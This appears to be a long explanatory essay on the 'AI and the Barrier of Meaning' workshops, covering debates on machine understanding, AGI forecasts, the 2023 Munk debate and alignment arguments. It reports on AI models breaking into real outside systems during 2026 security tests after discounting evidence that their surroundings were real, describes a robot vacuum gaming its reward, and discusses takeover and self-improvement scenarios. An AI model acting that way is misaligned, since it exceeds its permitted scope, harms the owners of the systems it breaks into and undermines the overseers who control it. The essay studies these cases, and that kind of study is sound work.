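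Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions on visual tasks that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses. The participants were right that good ImageNet scores did not mean a model could see as well as a person, and much better models still cannot.

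Yet in the same year AI achieved mathematical results that people had been unable to reach. Kelly and colleagues mention formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Such results are strong evidence that shortcuts don't explain all of AI's success, because an open problem has no known solution to memorise and a cue word like "not" doesn't lead to a proof.

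These results are compatible with the errors about coffee mugs, because a mathematician can run a model many times and keep only the proof that passes the checker. Somebody who asks about a picture usually asks once and has no checker. The organisers had asked how much understanding AI systems need to work reliably. The answer seems to depend a good deal on whether anyone can easily check the result.

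### The 2023 workshop

By 2023, LLMs had made the question of understanding much more contentious. That April, Mitchell, Moses and Tyler Millhouse held a second workshop, "AI and the Barrier of Meaning 2". The Santa Fe Institute's event page listed three possibilities. It may be a category error to talk about understanding in an LLM. LLMs may form compressed theories of the world, as people do. Or they may have only enormous systems of correlations that can still do everything human understanding does, which the page calls "competence without comprehension".

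Mitchell and Krakauer, who had asked nearly the same questions in their paper, used the history of astronomy to illustrate what they meant by compression. Ptolemy described the planets' movements with circles upon circles, Kepler replaced these with ellipses, and Newton explained the ellipses with gravity. Mitchell and Krakauer thought that the LLMs of the time lacked this sort of understanding. But they asked whether it would still make sense to call a correlation a shortcut if it worked as well as a concept, and suggested that AI might have created new modes of understanding.

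Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey that asked 480 language researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Fifty-one percent agreed and 49 percent disagreed. The question was about what is possible in principle, so those who agreed may still have thought that existing models understood nothing.

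Unlike the 2018 meeting, the second workshop included people who thought LLMs understood a good deal. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google had written that such systems "in a very real sense understand a wide range of concepts". The programme, the Santa Fe Institute's *AI and the Barrier of Meaning 2*, also lists a talk by the linguist Tal Linzen titled "Language models can learn semantics, no matter how you define it". Gopnik, in her title, called generative AIs "cultural technologies, not agents". Mitchell and Krakauer describe a similar view, that an LLM is more like a library than a librarian because it stores human knowledge without knowing anything.

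According to the Santa Fe Institute's account, the participants agreed that fluency is not the same as human thinking or understanding. Anna Ivanova, a cognitive scientist then at MIT, said that understanding goes beyond the language system. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, equated it with using models of the world to make predictions, and thought LLMs worked because text is much easier to predict than video. The philosopher David Chalmers suspected that the word "understanding" was too vague, and proposed distinguishing different kinds of understanding so that people could at least agree that a model has some and lacks others.

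### Looking inside the models

If LLMs do form compressed theories, researchers might be able to find them. Keller and Eisenmann review work showing that some artificial neurons respond to specific concepts, and that LLMs contain circuits for multi-step reasoning. They also argue that a simple training goal does not tell you how simple the resulting system is. They therefore think sceptics misunderstand optimisation when they claim, as they often do, that a program trained only to predict the next word must be repeating memorised patterns.

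Mondorf and colleagues looked for abstractions in the best model in their puzzle study. They recorded its internal activity after it had read the examples for each puzzle, then checked whether puzzles with the same kind of change, such as moving or recolouring objects, produced more similar activity than puzzles with different changes. At one of the later layers, puzzles with the same kind of change did so 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The figure was still 72 percent when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike, so appearance does not explain the result.

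This suggests that the model represents something more abstract than the colours on the grid. The similarity was weaker, at about 65 percent, for puzzles that shared one of ConceptARC's concepts, so the model's categories do not quite match those of the people who designed the test. The researchers note that they have found only a correlation, and nobody has shown that the model uses these categories to solve the puzzles. One could test this by altering the model's activity on one puzzle to resemble its activity on a different group of puzzles, then checking whether its answer changes accordingly.

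Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, think that behaviour is the only evidence needed, and that nobody has defined well enough what to look for inside a system. On their definition, a system understands a subject if its average score on questions about it is high (say, at least 70 percent) and it almost never gives a ridiculous answer (say, less than once in a thousand questions). This allows for ordinary mistakes, which people make too. In 2024 they judged that LLMs met the standard only in very narrow subjects, such as naming capital cities.

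To be 95 percent confident that ridiculous answers are rarer than one in a thousand, an examiner would have to ask about 3,000 randomly chosen questions and get no ridiculous answers. Asking for explanations reduces the number of questions needed, because a good explanation also answers many similar questions. But the test can only persuade people who accept that behaviour is enough to show understanding. Someone who agrees with Searle could still deny that a model understood any of the 3,000 questions, even if it answered them all perfectly.

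## What does the workshop's view imply for AGI forecasts and AI risk?

The workshop report gives no date for human-level AI and does not discuss catastrophe. Mitchell took a position on both in her 2018 *New York Times* essay, and it is easy to confuse her views there with the report's. In a 2020 article about the report, *AI's struggle to reach "understanding" and "meaning"*, TechTalks wrote that Mitchell suspected something more fundamental than scale was missing, although the report had left that question open.

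In the essay, Mitchell disputed two forecasts. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, said in November 2015 that over the next five to ten years his company would push its AI to get better than people at "vision, hearing, language, general cognition". Shane Legg, the chief scientist of DeepMind, predicted that AI would pass the human level in the mid-2020s. Mitchell had watched similar predictions fail for decades and was "certain" that these would fail too. She thought the danger was that people would trust AI systems too much and give them too much autonomy without knowing their limits. She quoted the AI researcher Pedro Domingos, who wrote that the real problem with computers is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world".

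One can build a longer argument from these remarks:

1. Machines lack humanlike understanding.
2. General ability requires humanlike understanding.
3. Bigger networks and more data will not supply it.
4. So human-level AI is not near.
5. So a catastrophe caused by superintelligent AI is not a pressing concern.

The essay supports the first four claims but never states the fifth outright. The workshop as a whole endorsed only something like the first. A person can accept some of these claims and reject the rest, as several people connected with the workshop have done.

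### Does general ability require understanding?

The argument only works if "understanding" means the same thing throughout. If it means being able to use a concept flexibly in new situations, then general ability requires understanding almost by definition, but whether machines lack it depends on their test results, which change every few months. If it means grasping a situation by the same inner process that people use, machines may never do that, but it is not obvious that general ability requires it. Mitchell's evidence in the essay was all about behaviour, such as mistranslations and misread pictures, but she concluded that programs do not understand their inputs "in any humanlike way".

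AGI is a standard of performance, so competence without comprehension would be enough to meet it. A chess program beats every grandmaster without knowing what a game is. But chess has fixed rules and a clear result, and models still do worst at work that has neither. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, its employees found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

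This gap is what we would expect if machines lacked some kind of understanding that good judgement requires. But it could also come from how models are trained. Reinforcement learning needs a score, so companies have trained models most heavily on tasks where a computer can check the answer. If training fully explains the gap, the gap should shrink as researchers find ways to score judgement. METR finds that models are also improving at hard-to-score tasks, which fits the training explanation a little better but does not rule out a lack of understanding.

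Individual blunders are even weaker evidence. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a public discussion with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Mitchell described asking ChatGPT to draw a room without an elephant. It produced a picture with an elephant and told her there wasn't one. Narayanan explained that the chatbot passed the request to a separate image generator and could not see the result. A person who could not see the picture would make the same mistake.

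### Would bigger networks have been enough?

Companies kept building bigger networks after 2018, against Mitchell's advice. By June 2023 Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, had become worried about superhuman AI. He told The Hub, a Canadian news site, that the progress that changed his mind came just from more computing power and data, not from scientific advances.

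By contrast, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. He added that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders usually estimated. So Mitchell was partly right that size alone would not be enough.

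But the better methods did not come from the research programme she had in mind. The writer Benjamin Todd lists four drivers of progress: initial training on large datasets, reinforcement learning, more computing time for each answer, and software that lets models act as agents. Only reinforcement learning draws much on psychology, mainly on old experiments on reward in animals. Kaplan's statement also doesn't show that scale was unimportant. A more efficient algorithm achieves more with the same computers, and Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

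Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, agreed with Mitchell that LLMs lacked essential components. In the same series of interviews, he bet that models like ChatGPT would disappear within five years. With eighteen months left, such models are still at the core of the leading systems.

Even if LLMs were a dead end, AGI would not necessarily be far away. Other researchers are working on causal models, on robots that learn through their bodies, and on programs that develop like infants. In 2005, few people in AI expected much from deep neural networks. Doubts about the current method are therefore a reason to be unsure when AGI will arrive.

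### How have the forecasts fared?

Mitchell's confidence came largely from the history of the field. The slides for a talk also titled *Artificial Intelligence and the Barrier of Meaning* quote a 1958 newspaper report that the US Navy expected an early neural network to walk, talk and be conscious. In 1965 Herbert Simon, another founder of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Minsky said that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. These failures are good reasons to discount enthusiasm, but any invention that takes a long time to develop will have been wrongly forecast many times before it arrives.

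Zuckerberg's ten-year deadline passed in November 2025. It was a goal for his company, but as a forecast it failed, at least for vision. *Humanity's First Exam* found that the best models were still making mistakes about simple pictures a year after the deadline.

Legg's forecast is harder to score. Mitchell took it from a wiki about the future, and the quoted sentence does not define "human-level". Legg was about right if the term means doing as well as a typical adult on most written tests of knowledge and reasoning. But if it means doing most of a skilled professional's intellectual work to the standard an employer expects, AI was still short of the human level in late 2026.

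*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) provides the clearest evidence for this. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. Several of these are failures of metacognition, which was on the workshop's list. However, most adults would not meet Epoch's standard either, and two models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

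Progress towards the stricter definition has been fast. METR records how long skilled people take to do each task, and a model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold each year, and if the trend held, it would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by late 2027. The tasks largely involve software and have checkable answers, and a model that fails half the time needs somebody to catch its failures.

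Mitchell was therefore right about Zuckerberg, and right about Legg under the stricter definition. But "certain" was too strong in 2018, because Legg's forecast came roughly true under one reasonable definition.

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, the opposite of the mistake Mitchell warned about. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. The public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months typically took six to eighteen. Todd had expected models to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September. These were mostly short-range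 forecasts of things that are easy to count, so they do not show how long models will take to learn good judgement. A single period of fast progress could also make a whole group of cautious forecasters look bad at once.

AI may also be speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an outside assessment of Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own work on AI research probably accounted for most of the increase. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Outsiders can't check much of this, because the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October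 2026* (2026). Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret what they had seen. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found a clear acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warned that it might not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

Rodney Brooks, who was at the workshop, made predictions that are easier to check. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of them with dates, which he scores every New Year's Day. He did not expect a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He wrote "not in my lifetime", by which he meant not before 2050, for a robot that understands people as a six-year-old does. He also expected the next big thing after deep learning to appear between 2023 and 2027, and later decided that it was LLMs. That was a good guess at the date, though LLMs are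 a kind of deep learning. The two predictions about robots are more relevant to the barrier of meaning, and both dates are more than twenty years away.

### Does the risk depend on the date?

Bengio told The Hub that he would be worried even if AGI were twenty years away, because preparing takes time, and pointed to how little people had done about climate change over several decades. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues more generally that when to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If AGI were thirty years away and making it safe took twenty-five, work would have to start within five years. Nobody knows either number, and a modest chance of an early arrival may be enough to justify starting now.

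LeCun answered that nobody could have made turbojets safe in 1930, before anyone had built one. This objection has some merit, since research on the wrong design may be wasted. But engineers made jets safe partly by investigating crashes, and that method works only if people survive the early failures. The objection is also weaker now than it was in 2023, because researchers can study models that write software and run programs by themselves.

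The barrier of meaning is less reassuring if a machine could become generally capable without understanding what people mean. AGI could then arrive sooner than the workshop's view suggests, and it would be more likely to misread its instructions.

### The Munk Debate

Mitchell argued publicly at least twice against the idea that AI poses an existential risk. In 2021 she debated Russell on a podcast (CHAI, *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*, 2021). On 22 June 2023, in Toronto, she and LeCun opposed the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark supported the motion.

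Mitchell had told The Hub beforehand that AI systems were tools, with no desires or agency of their own, and that reports to the contrary tended to leave out the people involved. Newspapers had described GPT-4 hiring a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Mitchell looked into it and found that a person had suggested the idea and done all the typing, since GPT-4 had no access to the web. She thought that harm by bad actors was the only plausible route to catastrophe, but she doubted that AI added much to that risk, because a complex society has layers of institutions and technology that protect it against sudden shocks.

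She was right to correct the CAPTCHA story, but the details are now out of date. Models now use the web and act for hours without a person typing for them. To do this, they need a task and a way to keep working on it, but not desires. The point about resilience holds up better, though the shocks societies have survived so far did not come from an opponent that could plan around their defences.

Tegmark described three ways AI could lead to disaster. An AI might pursue a goal that conflicts with ours, malicious people might use AI to kill, or competition might force companies, armies and governments to hand their decisions to machines. Mitchell saw no evidence for the third and did not expect AI to become capable or autonomous enough for it "in any near future". Yet the third scenario begins with people giving machines too much autonomy, which she had warned about in 2018, although Tegmark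 was imagining machines that are good at the job.

Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, tabulated the four debaters' positions, while admitting a strong bias towards Bengio and Tegmark. The table shows that the two sceptics had little in common. Mitchell did not think superhuman AI was possible in the foreseeable future, whereas LeCun thought it was and expected engineers to keep it under control. If LeCun was right about the timing, safety would depend on whether engineers could control it. He told The Hub that he had a potential solution but had not built it, "so we don't know if it works".

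Much of the argument was about timing and LLMs, although the motion set no date and did not mention LLMs. A disaster that is forty years away is still a threat, even if nobody needs to escape it today.

The sceptics won narrowly. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives a three-point swing in their favour, and according to a comment under von Wendt's post, support for the motion fell from 67 to 64 percent. Munk Debates (2023) also said that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions, but a net figure can't show that, since people may have moved in both directions. Von Wendt writes that the voting system broke down at the end and the audience voted later by email, so a three-point change may mean nothing.

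### Can people give an AI its goals?

Mitchell made a more theoretical objection in a December 2022 essay for Quanta Magazine, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* Alignment is the problem of getting AI to do what people want. In one of her examples, a man connected his robot vacuum cleaner to a neural network that rewarded speed and punished bumps to the front, and the vacuum learned to drive backwards.

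The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that the same thing could happen on a disastrous scale. He reasoned that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and that almost any goal gives an intelligent agent reasons to survive and gather resources. In his best-known example, a superintelligent machine told to make paper clips takes over the world to make more of them. Mitchell replied that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure intelligence that has no goal until people insert one. She argued that human intelligence is closely tied to our values, our sense of self and our surroundings. She thought it much more likely that a generally intelligent machine would have to develop its goals through a social and cultural upbringing of its own.

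Critics in the alignment field replied that she was wrong to think they assume people can insert goals into a machine. Much of their worry is that nobody knows how to, so a machine might end up with goals that no one chose. The critics are right on this point. If a machine's goals grow out of its upbringing, whoever trains it has less control over them, and a bad upbringing is another way for things to go wrong.

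According to a comment on von Wendt's post, Mitchell said at the debate that a superintelligent AI would obviously not misinterpret our goals. The commenter replied that it might understand them perfectly and not care. A confidence trickster, for example, understands very well what his victims want. But Bostrom's first claim doesn't prove much by itself. As another commenter pointed out, it establishes only that a clever machine *could* have terrible goals, and it may still be fairly easy to train one that doesn't.

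Mitchell's more useful argument is that a machine must be able to grasp humanlike concepts before anyone can teach it ethical ones, such as when it is kind to withhold the truth. On that view, the barrier of meaning is part of the alignment problem, so research on machine understanding also contributes to alignment.

### Where others at the workshop stood

The workshop's three organisers did not share one view of AI risk. In May 2023 one of them, Dawn Song, signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A year later she co-wrote an article in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks, with co-authors including Bengio and Russell.

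Bart Selman, a workshop participant, took long-term AI risks seriously, though he presumably shared the other participants' intuition about machines. In 2009, before deep learning took off, he and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft chaired a panel of AI researchers who mostly doubted that machine intelligence would suddenly explode but wanted more research on the possibility. In 2015 Selman signed an open letter calling for work on keeping AI robust and beneficial.

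Others held views closer to Mitchell's. In *Science* in 2025, workshop participants Alison Gopnik and Cosma Shalizi and two colleagues developed Gopnik's view of AI as a cultural technology. They compared large models to writing and markets, and argued that it is a mistake to treat the models as agents on the way to superintelligence. Brooks wrote in 2017 that superintelligent machines would not take people by surprise, because the world would have changed a great deal by the time anyone could build them.

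### The break-ins of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

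Mitchell anticipated much of this in her essay. People gave a system more autonomy than its judgement warranted, and the system misjudged its situation. A person who began to suspect that the computers were real would probably have stopped to ask, which takes metacognition.

But the systems in Mitchell's examples were dangerous because they did their jobs badly, whereas these models were skilled enough to get into real computers. A weaker model with equally poor judgement would have done no damage. Bengio or Tegmark could cite the incidents as a small case of a capable machine pursuing a task in a way that nobody wanted. Some sceptics remain unpersuaded. In an interview, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), Kaplan discussed that year's incidents with rogue agents and still thought that those who predict doom are mistaken. The incidents involved no superintelligence,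 and the immediate fault was a configuration error that people could fix. But they show that a machine can have enough skill to do harm before it can reliably tell a test from the real world.
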